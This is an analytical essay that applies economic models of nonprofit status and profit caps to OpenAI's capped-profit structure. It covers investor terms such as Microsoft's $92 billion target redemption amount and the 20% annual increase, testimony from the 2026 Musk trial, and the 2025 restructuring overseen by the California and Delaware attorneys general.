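With *m* at 2 and *a* at 0.5, an altruistic founder of a for-profit and a selfish founder of a nonprofit each put in 4 units of cost-cutting effort. Their products are equal in quality, so even someone who could measure quality perfectly could not tell from quality alone whether a founder had good motives or weak incentives.

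Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that when customers can't see how much a founder cares, nonprofit status may signal it. They don't model this, but they note that the single-crossing condition holds, so altruistic founders find nonprofit status less burdensome than selfish founders do. Extending the example shows when the signal would work. Half the founders are now altruistic and half are selfish, and customers set the price for each status based on which founders they expect to have chosen it.

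| Value of the product at full quality | Selfish founder chooses | Altruistic founder chooses | What the status reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nothing |
| 85 | For-profit | Nonprofit | The founder's motives |
| 100 | For-profit | For-profit | Nothing |

At a value of 58, every founder chooses nonprofit status, so customers can't infer anyone's motives from it. They still get a better product from selfish founders, who put 4 units of effort into cutting costs instead of 16. At 85, a selfish founder would earn 29 as a for-profit and 25.5 as a nonprofit, so she chooses for-profit status even though nonprofits receive a higher price. An altruistic founder, who counts lower quality as a loss to herself, gets 23.5 as a nonprofit and 21 as a for-profit, so she chooses nonprofit status, which now reveals her motives. At 100, even the altruistic founder does better as a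 for-profit.

A legal form that changes behaviour without revealing motives in one industry can therefore reveal motives in a more profitable one. It can also be unnecessary for a founder whose altruism is already well known, because customers will trust her and pay a high price even if she runs a for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer's example is Mother Teresa, who could presumably have assured everyone of her commitment to caring for the poor even if she had run a company.

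### How a cap changes the reward for an extra dollar

A nonprofit founder in the model values an extra dollar of profit at *d*, however much the organisation earns. A capped investor instead keeps all of each extra dollar until she reaches the cap, and none after that. Glaeser and Shleifer did not study caps, so the consequences below come from applying their reasoning to a capped payoff, not from evidence of how capped companies have behaved.

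In the model, *d* is 1 below the cap and 0 above it. TechCrunch's investor had a cap of $1 billion. If she were certain that her stake would end up worth $300 million, the cap would give her no reason to behave differently from an investor in an ordinary start-up.

In practice she doesn't know what her stake will be worth. If cutting a cost would add a dollar to the stake's value however well the company does, she keeps that dollar only if the stake ends up below the cap. If the chance of reaching the cap is 5%, the dollar is worth 95 cents to her. In the example above, she would then put 14.4 units of effort into cutting costs, compared with 16 for an uncapped founder. If the chance rose to 50%, she would put in only 4 units, the same as the nonprofit founder.

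A cap changes incentives substantially only when investors think they have a good chance of reaching it. For a young company with a high cap, that may not happen until long after the company has made important choices about how to build its technology.

#### Gambles

A cap has a more useful effect on the appeal of extreme gambles. For example, investors might have a claim on the first 100 that a company earns, with the rest going to a charity. The company can choose among three plans with the following average payoffs.

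| Plan | Investors without a cap | Investors with a cap of 100 | Charity, if there is a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn 80 for certain | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 1,000, otherwise nothing | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% chance of 100, otherwise nothing | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Without a cap, investors who care only about the average return prefer a small chance of 1,000 to a certain 80. With the cap, that gamble is worth only 10 to them, so they would reject it. This might matter a great deal in AI, where investors could otherwise favour reckless plans because success would bring enormous profits.

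A cap reduces the value of returns above the limit, but investors still have a strong interest in improving their chance of reaching it. For example, the capped investors still prefer a 90% chance of 100 to a certain 80. If releasing a system before finishing its safety tests made a company more likely to reach the cap, capped investors would have a financial reason to support the early release. These payoffs also exclude harm to people outside the company.

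The charity has the opposite financial interest. It receives nothing unless earnings exceed 100, so it gains only from the 10% chance of 1,000. Directors who cared only about the charity's income would choose the gamble that their capped investors reject. At OpenAI, the charity entitled to the money above the caps also controlled the company. Its directors had a duty to pursue its mission, and those who took that duty seriously would consider more than the charity's income. Still, the cap alone would not have made the people in control more cautious, and it gave their organisation a financial interest in the most extreme outcomes.

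#### Speed

When a cap is a fixed dollar amount, investors who expect to reach it can do better only by being paid sooner. At a 10% annual discount rate, $1 billion is worth about $621 million today if it is paid in five years and about $149 million if it is paid in 20. A hundredfold return amounts to roughly 151% a year over five years and 26% a year over 20.

An uncapped investor would accept a delay if it made the company valuable enough. A capped investor who expects to reach the cap anyway gains nothing from that extra value, so she would prefer the company to bring in money quickly. A safety programme that delayed revenue for several years would be unattractive to her, even if it greatly increased what the company could eventually earn. The company could compensate investors for waiting by raising the cap each year, but they could then take more money before the charity received anything.

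#### Who makes the decisions

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the person whose profits are limited also decides whether to cut quality. OpenAI's outside investors had little say in management, so a cap on their returns could affect the company's choices only indirectly, for instance by changing what they demanded before providing more money. Employees also held capped stakes and had more direct influence over the work, so the cap might have affected them more, though it would have made little difference if they didn't expect to reach it.

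### The case that the form does neither

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects both the claim that nonprofit status improves incentives and the claim that it signals trustworthiness.

On incentives, the article argues that nonprofit and for-profit managers are both better off providing low quality, because it costs less and takes less work. A nonprofit manager who can't take home the savings can still enjoy the extra leisure. Comparing how much the two gain from cheating is a mistake, because each will do whatever is best for herself. Since customers can see prices but not quality, the market price falls until neither kind of provider can offer anything but the lowest quality.

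The 2026 article conflicts with Glaeser and Shleifer's model because it makes a different assumption about effort. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that cheating harms the founder in a non-financial way, such as by damaging their reputation, and they list this among their model's critical assumptions. The 2026 article assumes that cheating also takes less effort.

The earlier example can include both possibilities. Let *E* now stand for the amount of quality the founder cuts. Each unit cut still reduces her payoff by 1, through effort, reputation or conscience, but it also spares her work worth *s*. A for-profit founder sets *K*′(*E*) = 1 − *s*, and a nonprofit founder sets *dK*′(*E*) = 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.5, the for-profit founder cuts 64 units and the nonprofit founder cuts 16, both far more than before. Once *s* reaches 1, both cut as much as they can, so the founder's status makes no difference.

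The article's argument therefore holds for work that is easier as well as cheaper to do badly, unless shame or fear for one's reputation outweighs the convenience. Safety testing could well be such work, since skipping a test saves both money and staff time. Removing the profit motive would then be less effective than Hansmann hoped. How much less depends on the people involved, because engineers who would be ashamed to skip a test have a reason to run it that the article's argument leaves out.

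According to the article, signalling can fail because nonprofit status can cost an untrustworthy, inefficient provider less than it costs a trustworthy one. A provider that would have earned little as a for-profit gives up little by becoming a nonprofit. For example, a mission-committed founder with a well-run company might give up 20 in expected profit. If she values the charity's dollars at 60 cents each, her net loss is 8. A selfish founder with a badly run company might give up only 5, but he places no value on the charity's dollars, so he loses the full 5. If outsiders' trust is worth 6 to each founder, only the selfish one will become a nonprofit.

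In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, too, founders with lower production costs choose for-profit status, while those with higher costs choose to be nonprofits. Nonprofit status may therefore be evidence of weak business prospects, good motives or both.

Even so, the article goes too far in concluding that the nonprofit form cannot be an effective signal. Its premise that trustworthy providers are not necessarily more likely to choose the form shows that the signal can fail, but whether it does depends on how trustworthiness and efficiency are correlated. If the mission-committed founder and the selfish one ran equally profitable companies, the committed founder would lose less by giving up the same money, so her choice would still be informative. Hwang and Lund cite some evidence that supports the article's doubts. In a 2008 study, Anup Malani and Guy David analysed whether nonprofits mention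 their status in their advertising, and argued against the idea that the status signals quality.

The objection applies even more strongly to a profit cap than to a nonprofit. A nonprofit gives up the right to distribute even modest profits, whereas a mediocre business with a 100x cap probably gives up nothing.

The article also points out that other ways of reducing customers' uncertainty make the nonprofit form less necessary. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar, 2024) describes for-profit founders who commit to high quality through small-scale philanthropy instead of becoming nonprofits, and who use certification to sustain quality that outsiders cannot observe. Similarly, an AI company without a cap might give the public better evidence by letting independent experts check its safety work.

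### How a sacrifice could change the people who work there

Bernard Enjolras, citing earlier researchers, writes that a ban on distributing profits neither guarantees trustworthiness nor fully describes what makes voluntary organisations distinctive. Hwang and Lund try to identify what else matters in their theory of "purposeful enterprise". They ask how businesses without shareholders succeed. Without investors to monitor them, managers might work less or pay themselves too much, yet only 1,214 of 6,093 US hospitals are for-profit.

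Hwang and Lund argue that a clear purpose can do some of what shareholders do in other organisations. It helps managers choose between conflicting goals. Patagonia, a clothing company whose stated purpose is to save the planet, expanded its repair and second-hand programmes knowing that they would reduce sales of new products. Purpose also motivates employees, who may work harder if they know that their work will benefit the mission and not shareholders. Financial rewards can weaken this kind of motivation, according to behavioural economics research that Hwang and Lund cite. Employees who believe in the purpose may also hold managers to it.

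However, employees must think the purpose is authentic, and Hwang and Lund argue that this depends on the organisation sacrificing profit for it. Nonprofits have an advantage because they can't distribute profits at all. Hwang and Lund oppose laws that would require every company to adopt a purpose, since employees would no longer see it as sincere. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, by contrast, a legally imposed limit would soften a founder's incentives as much as a voluntary one.

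On this theory, revealing motives and changing behaviour are parts of one process. Employees see their employer give something up and conclude that it means what it says, so they work differently. In *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, Valentinov (2006) makes the related argument that "switching off the profit motive" allows an organisation to adopt a mission that directly satisfies people's nonmonetary motives, without having to make money first.

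Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people in 429 firms, which found better financial results where employees had a strong and clear sense of purpose. That supports their claim that purpose is good for business, though success might also make it easier for employees to believe in their firm's purpose. The study is much weaker evidence about safety, because a company could use its employees' extra effort to develop a dangerous technology faster.

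A profit cap fits the theory less well than nonprofit status does, because employees have to judge the company's sincerity from a promise. Employees who hold capped shares also gain financially as the company's value rises, until their returns reach the cap. On Hwang and Lund's account of motivation, OpenAI's equity awards could have weakened the commitment to its mission that had helped it recruit from better-paying companies when it was purely a nonprofit.

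Hwang and Lund's account of OpenAI's board also suggests that limiting profit would still leave personal rivalries and concern for reputation to influence how directors govern. Most of the directors were independent and had no equity in the company when the board fired Altman in 2023. Hwang and Lund attribute the split to personal conflicts, rather than the conflict between safety and profit that news reports generally described, and say the board may have acted partly out of self-interest. One director had threatened to quit after a colleague was promoted to his level. Another had co-written *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET brief on costly signals, which praised Anthropic for avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged. Altman was unhappy about the criticism and wanted an apology.

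## How much did OpenAI's investors give up, and how did the terms change?

How much OpenAI's investors gave up under the profit cap depended on terms the company negotiated privately with each of them. OpenAI published the cap multiple for the first round in 2019. Outsiders learned most of the other terms from press leaks in 2023 and from evidence in Musk's lawsuit, which a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard in spring 2026.

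### What the public knew at each date

In March 2019, OpenAI described its 100x cap for first-round investors as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and said it expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress. TechCrunch reported the same day that some people considered the structure "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals.

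Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said Microsoft was not part of the 100x round but declined to disclose Microsoft's cap, as Kahn reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). According to court documents reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft contributed 85% of the limited partners' money. The only publicly known cap, 100x, therefore applied to at most 15% of that money.

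In 2021, Altman said that the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors, which fitted the promise of lower multiples. In February that year, while negotiating with Microsoft, he wrote to its executives that he was happy to move significantly from the draft terms and that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In March, the two companies agreed on an investment of up to $2 billion. GeekWire found that they did not make it public until January 2023.

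More details leaked that month, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion. Fortune (2023), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment. Microsoft would then hold a 49% stake, other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. Global Venturing's *Tech's greatest deal had been YouTube by Sequoia* added that OpenAI would repay its first investors before Microsoft, and that Microsoft's 49% would end at a "hard cap".

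The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) gave the size of that cap, citing documents that Fortune had seen. Microsoft could recover its $13 billion investment and receive $92 billion in profits. Other investors could receive up to $150 billion, and OpenAI would then own itself again. On these terms, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $205 billion in profits before Microsoft reached its limit: about $17 billion while Microsoft took 75%, and about $188 billion while it took 49%.

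The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that payouts could rise by 20% a year instead of stopping at a fixed limit. The Economist later reported that the increases would start in 2025 and apply to the 100x cap. OpenAI did not announce the change.

Anyone who followed the news closely in 2023 could therefore have known most of the terms, but the reports were easy to misread. The nonprofit's 2% was its share only while investors were still collecting their returns, though it sounded like its entire stake. Not For Private Gain, the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, lists the nonprofit's financial stake before the change as about 2% of the equity plus all profits above the caps.

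The falling multiples were also a poor guide to how much investors gave up. An investor who buys in when a company is worth $1 billion reaches a 100x cap when it is worth $100 billion, assuming that later share sales don't dilute her stake. If she buys in at $29 billion, roughly the valuation Fortune reported for OpenAI in January 2023, she doesn't reach a 7x cap until the company is worth $203 billion, about twice as much as in the first case.

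### The figures from the trial

The $92 billion figure appeared again in a January 2023 memo from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, to its board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the memo on 11 May 2026. Luciano-Adams (2026) gives the fullest account in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, explaining that Microsoft had a "target redemption amount" of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment.

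A target redemption amount was the total an investor could receive before its claim ended, so it was in effect that investor's cap. Microsoft's was $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment, which is consistent with Altman's remark about single digits. If the $92 billion came on top of the original $13 billion, as the 2023 leak suggested, the multiple was about eight. The sum was the most Microsoft could receive under the terms at that point, and Microsoft could have expected much less, although Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a goal.

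David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on tax law and nonprofits. By his account, OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every target redemption amount in full. The nonprofit's amount was $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of the total. Microsoft's was about 15 times larger, and Schizer asked whether its contribution was really 15 times more important.

The nonprofit received its $6.08 billion claim in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million in the agreement. The claim was 100 times that value, the same multiple that first-round investors received. The nonprofit's share was small because its contribution was given a low value.

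Schizer was a witness for one side, but his total is close to an independent estimate. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's calculation that the caps added up to about $272 billion.

Nadella objected to Molo's emphasis on the $92 billion. According to Luciano-Adams, he replied, "You should write '92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'" He said that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing resources to a start-up and spent heavily on top of the $13 billion. GeekWire reported that he confirmed the memo's figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

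Nadella had a point. A high multiple can be fair payment for a risky investment, so it does not prove that the cap was a sham. If Microsoft expected to receive either the full $92 billion or nothing, it needed a 14% chance of success to break even, before accounting for the time it would wait to be paid. A first-round investor with a 100x cap needed a 1% chance.

The nonprofit's 2.2% was also only its share of the first $275 billion. The nonprofit owned the residual too, which was whatever was left after OpenAI had paid all the capped claims. This table shows what the nonprofit would have received, on Schizer's figures, if the caps had never increased.

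| Total paid out | Investors and other capped claimants | Nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $269 billion | $6 billion | 2% |
| $500 billion | $269 billion | $231 billion | 46% |
| $1 trillion | $269 billion | $731 billion | 73% |
| $10 trillion | $269 billion | $9.7 trillion | 97% |

Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world. On these figures, the nonprofit would have received 90% of OpenAI's payouts only if they totalled about $2.7 trillion.

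People who thought such sums were plausible considered the caps extremely valuable to the nonprofit. Thezvi argues that most of OpenAI's expected profits come from futures in which it makes more than $1 trillion, so most of those expected profits belonged to the nonprofit. He quotes a calculation, which he calls "deeply silly", that values OpenAI at $30.9 trillion and leaves Microsoft with less than 1% of that. His broader argument doesn't require a valuation that high, but it does require a substantial chance of profits far beyond those of any existing company. People who saw no such chance could conclude from the same terms that the investors had given up almost nothing.

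### Why the sacrifice depends on the investor's forecast

An investor who accepts a profit cap in effect gives the charity a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. A call option is worth using only if the thing becomes more valuable than that price. Similarly, the charity receives everything above the cap and nothing if the return stays below it. To find the expected cost of the cap, the investor has to weight each possible loss by how likely she thinks it is.

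Suppose an investor puts in $10 million under a 100x cap, so she can receive at most $1 billion. The only outcome above the cap that she considers possible is a 300x return, or $3 billion, which would mean giving up $2 billion. If she thinks this has a 1% chance, the cap's expected cost to her is $20 million, twice her investment. If she thinks it has a 0.01% chance, the expected cost is $0.2 million. Her expected sacrifice under the same contract is therefore 100 times larger in the first case.

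How much an investor gives up by accepting a cap depends on the spread of returns she expects as well as the average. On a $10 million investment, a 10% chance of 30x and a 1% chance of 300x are both worth $30 million on average. A 100x cap takes nothing from the first investment but two-thirds of the expected return from the second. An investor who accepts a cap is giving away an option on the returns above it, and options are generally more valuable when the outcome is more uncertain.

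The expected cost would be easier for outsiders to judge if the cap were lower, as TechCrunch suggested.

| What the investor expects from $10 million | Expected cost of a 100x cap | Expected cost of a 20x cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 300x | $20 million | $28 million |
| 0.01% chance of 300x | $0.2 million | $0.28 million |
| 10% chance of 50x | Nothing | $30 million |

Reducing the cap from 100x to 20x makes fairly little difference to someone who believes in the extreme outcome. But an investor who hopes for a large, conventional success would expect a 100x cap to cost her nothing and a 20x cap to cost her a lot. She could accept the 100x cap without caring about OpenAI's mission at all, so accepting it might reflect modest expectations as easily as commitment to the mission.

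On 14 July 2019, shortly before Microsoft's investment, the company's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", but regarded it as Altman's decision. She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from any capped return on the investment.

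The email is useful evidence because Hood was writing privately to colleagues who were deciding whether to invest, and had no obvious reason to understate the cap's importance. GeekWire, which found it among the court exhibits, warns that the exhibits were a partial record selected to support Musk's case. Even so, Hood's point about Azure does not depend on her forecast, because the cap limited only what Microsoft could earn as an investor in OpenAI, not as its supplier. Kahn had pointed out that some of the $1 billion might come back to Microsoft as payment for cloud services.

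OpenAI's public statements suggest much higher expectations. In 2019 it predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed, and it told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. If the founders believed this, they thought they were reserving most of an enormous fortune for the charity and would have seen the cap as a large sacrifice.

However, these statements were cheap talk. They made the cap sound generous to the public and OpenAI sound like a good investment, since a company worth many times the cap could pay its investors in full. TechCrunch compared the promise to "offering great terms on Martian real estate". The statements also describe what would happen if OpenAI built AGI, but not how likely that was, which an observer needs to know to calculate the cost. Founders who gave AGI a 20% chance would expect to give up 200 times as much as founders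 who gave it a 0.1% chance, and both could honestly have made the same announcement.

thezvi recalls that OpenAI had also warned that it might be hard to know what role money would play after AGI. An investor who took this seriously would care less about returns above the cap, because she would receive them mainly in futures where money might matter less. Even if she were certain that AGI was coming, she could feel that she was giving up little.

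### What the 20% annual increase would have done

The increase appeared in a footnote to Smith's memo, according to GeekWire. From 2025, Microsoft's target redemption amount would grow by 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it, and would also be adjusted for inflation. Molo pointed out that the $92 billion would more than double within about four years. Schizer objected that each increase for investors would reduce the residual meant for the nonprofit.

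To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that all $275 billion of capped claims grew at 20% a year and that OpenAI had $852 billion to distribute, which was its valuation at the time of the trial.

| Increases so far | All capped claims | Microsoft's claim | Residual from $852 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $275 billion | $92 billion | $577 billion |
| 1 | $330 billion | $110 billion | $522 billion |
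| 4 | $570 billion | $191 billion | $282 billion |
| 6 | $821 billion | $275 billion | $31 billion |
| 7 | $985 billion | $330 billion | Nothing |

The claims pass $852 billion at the seventh increase, which would come in 2031 if the first came in 2025. There would then be no residual, but the nonprofit would still have its own capped claim. That claim would be worth about $22 billion by then if it grew at the same rate and OpenAI could pay it in full.

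This calculation is simplified. The $852 billion valuation is an estimate of what OpenAI was worth, and the company did not have that much cash to pay out. The table also leaves out inflation and the claims of people who invested after 2023, which would both increase the capped claims. Any payments OpenAI had already made would reduce them. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had replaced the caps with ordinary shares, so the table shows what the old terms would have done if they had stayed in force.

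The most important simplification is that the company's value stays the same while investors' claims grow. If OpenAI's value grew by more than 20% a year, the amount left for the nonprofit would grow too. Its valuation rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $852 billion in 2026, although some of that came from new investment. The annual increase in the cap would have hurt the nonprofit most if OpenAI took a long time to succeed, or grew quickly for a few years and then levelled off before paying its investors.

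A reasonable argument for raising a cap over time is that investors who lose less by waiting have less reason to oppose safety work that delays revenue. But this argument doesn't require an increase of 20% a year. For an investor who discounts the future at 10% a year, a 10% annual increase would make her indifferent to a delay. At 20%, her claim becomes about 9% more valuable in today's money with every year that OpenAI takes to pay it, provided she is sure of being paid eventually, and the extra money comes from the charity.

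The increase also reduces what an investor gives up by accepting the cap. After seven increases, a 100x cap becomes about 358x. The investor who saw a 1% chance of a 300x return had an expected loss of $20 million under the original terms. If that return arrived after the seventh increase, she would keep all of it.

### The same name for different terms

OpenAI called itself a "capped-profit" company throughout these changes, which is the basis of what might be called the relabelling objection. Most outsiders knew the name but not the terms, so OpenAI could keep the name, and whatever trust came with it, while its investors gave up less. When Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI capped the profits of its investors and employees, his statement was consistent with both a fixed cap and one that would grow by 20% a year.

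If a company can loosen a profit cap without losing the public's trust, the cap was a weak signal from the start. This is a more serious objection than the complaint that OpenAI's terms became more generous to investors. A profit-focused organisation that expects to renegotiate privately can adopt a cap to gain trust, just as a mission-committed organisation would. An observer who can't see the terms can't tell the two apart, even if neither has changed them yet.

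This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A founder who was committed to the mission but badly needed money for computing power could have agreed to looser terms in one negotiation after another, each time believing that the alternative was worse for the mission. The company might have kept the old name because it was still accurate. The effect on an observer would be the same as if the company had planned it.

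Musk raised a similar objection in his testimony. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk about his earlier statement that OpenAI would not violate its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Ortutay reported in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) that Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point".

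Musk needed this distinction for his case, but it is reasonable. An investor is in the same financial position as an ordinary shareholder until her return reaches the cap. But it is hard to decide what counts as super high. In 2019, $275 billion would have seemed an extraordinary amount for a company with about 100 employees to owe its investors. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was valued at about three times that.

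This also limits the relabelling objection. Before the annual increases had accumulated, the caps could have transferred hundreds of billions of dollars to the nonprofit if OpenAI had proved to be worth its 2026 valuation. The multiples for new investors did fall, as OpenAI had promised. Newspapers published the most important terms within days of one another in January 2023, so a journalist or researcher could have stopped treating "capped-profit" as a fixed promise then. The objection is strongest for people who had only the company's own description, such as customers, many job applicants and perhaps some of the senators who heard Altman testify.

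An observer who knew the terms could also have judged OpenAI by whether it kept them. Accepting a limit of hundreds of billions of dollars was easy when the company had almost no products. Keeping that limit once the company was worth more would have been much harder, and therefore much better evidence that its leaders were committed to the mission.

### Who made the sacrifice?

The cap limited investors' returns but did not necessarily leave them worse off. They could decline OpenAI's offer if the cap made other investments more attractive, or they could ask for something in return. Microsoft received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. In 2023, it also negotiated to receive three-quarters of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its money. An investor who accepts a cap because the whole deal looks profitable gives up returns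 only compared with an uncapped deal, which OpenAI did not offer.

For this reason, accepting a cap is weak evidence of investors' devotion to the mission. Some may also have found the terms easy to accept for other reasons. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, for instance, would have given up money it was going to spend on charity anyway.

What the cap's designers gave up matters more than what the investors did. The designers could have started an ordinary company, in which they and their staff would have owned shares with no limit on their value. OpenAI's employees also had capped stakes, but the company did not publish how those caps worked, so outsiders cannot calculate how much employees stood to lose. Early employees who believed OpenAI would succeed may have given up more, relative to their wealth, than any investor.

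Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo asked why he had not given most of it to the nonprofit. Molo also read from Brockman's 2017 journal, in which Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion after OpenAI had removed the caps, so we can't infer from it how much he could have received under them. His journal entry may be more relevant. If he hoped for $1 billion in 2017, a cap that let him earn more than that would not have stopped him from reaching his goal. But people write all kinds of thoughts in journals, and a founder can want to become rich and also want most of the money to go to charity. The entry is some evidence that money mattered to him, but weak evidence about how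 he would have chosen between money and the mission.

#### Altman's lack of equity

The Decoder reported in 2023 that Altman was said to have no shares in OpenAI's for-profit company. If so, the cap cost him no returns of his own, whether he was committed to the mission or focused on profit. His support for the cap therefore couldn't show which he was, except to the extent that it made fundraising harder for his company.

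Going without equity was potentially a much larger sacrifice than accepting a cap, because a founder with no stake gives up his whole return rather than only the part above the cap. He forgoes money if the company becomes valuable at all, so an observer can recognise the sacrifice without knowing how likely he thought the most extreme outcomes were. Brockman's $30 billion gives a rough idea of how much a co-founder's stake could be worth.

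An observer might reasonably have taken Altman's lack of equity as better evidence of his motives than the cap, but a chief executive without equity can receive some later. The Decoder mentioned that Altman's position could change as part of the 2023 deal. If he expected to receive shares eventually, he was only postponing the reward.

The other is that Altman could benefit from OpenAI's success without owning any of it. In May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about his outside investments, noting that Brockman held stakes in two start-ups Altman had backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. GeekWire reported that Altman also faced questions at the trial about his financial ties to Helion Energy, a fusion start-up. Helion had been negotiating to supply OpenAI with an enormous amount of electricity.

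If OpenAI buys from companies in which Altman, its chief executive, has invested, he can profit from OpenAI's growth, and no cap limits how much. Anyone estimating what he gave up would therefore have to look at everything he owned, including stakes in companies that might do business with OpenAI. These connections don't prove that he made any decision for personal gain.

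## How was the cap removed, and who could have prevented it?

OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025 by exchanging its investors' capped claims for ordinary shares. The company was still losing money, so the cap had not yet cost any investor money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan and could have sued to stop it. They persuaded OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, but their agreements with the company did not preserve the cap.

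### Money that depended on a restructuring

In October 2024, OpenAI raised more than $6 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investment would become debt if OpenAI did not restructure and lift the caps within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

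These terms made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its promise, the opposite of a tied-hands commitment, which penalises breaking one. OpenAI may have had no better offer, since it needed enormous sums for computing power and its competitors could offer investors unlimited returns. But by the time anyone outside the company reviewed the restructuring, refusing it would have left OpenAI with less money and more debt.

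OpenAI first planned to remove the nonprofit's control as well as the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* dates the first news of the plan to September 2024, when reports also said Altman would receive equity worth billions of dollars. OpenAI later argued that it "must" restructure, and that a successful for-profit company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

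Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The company's lawyers answered on 15 May with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accuses the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

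By then OpenAI had changed its plan, announcing that month that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The revised plan still replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares, which put no limit on investors' returns. The new funding depended on removing the cap.

### What the attorneys general required

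Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or sell itself.

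The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs limits what shareholders may earn. Some of its protections also depend on the nonprofit's directors, who can give up the special shares and the control that comes with them. The directors must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the proposal. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto.

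The attorney general also relied "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI told him, including that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, but its announcement gives no valuation of what the nonprofit gave up.

Some critics doubted that the nonprofit's formal control meant much. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Transformer noted that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. Delaware required at least two directors who served only the nonprofit, but gave OpenAI a year to appoint the second.

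Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, was less dismissive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) lists 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It describes the rule about safety decisions as the most important gain.

#### The mission statement

The agreements left the nonprofit's legal mission unchanged, but OpenAI began describing it differently in the annual return that American charities file with the Internal Revenue Service. In its return for 2023, OpenAI referred to AI that "safely" benefits humanity and said the organisation was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it omitted both phrases and described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

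The removal of "safely" from the description on OpenAI's tax form is weak evidence of a change in priorities. The description isn't binding, and if the old wording never constrained OpenAI, removing it reveals little. OpenAI is still bound by the safety promises in the California memorandum, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes about them.

The other deletion is easier to connect to events. OpenAI had owed investors a return since 2019, so its claim to be free of financial pressure had been doubtful for years. The claim became very hard to defend in 2024, when OpenAI accepted money on the condition that it remove the cap on those returns.

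### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit owned the residual and a small capped claim. Afterwards it owned about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation.

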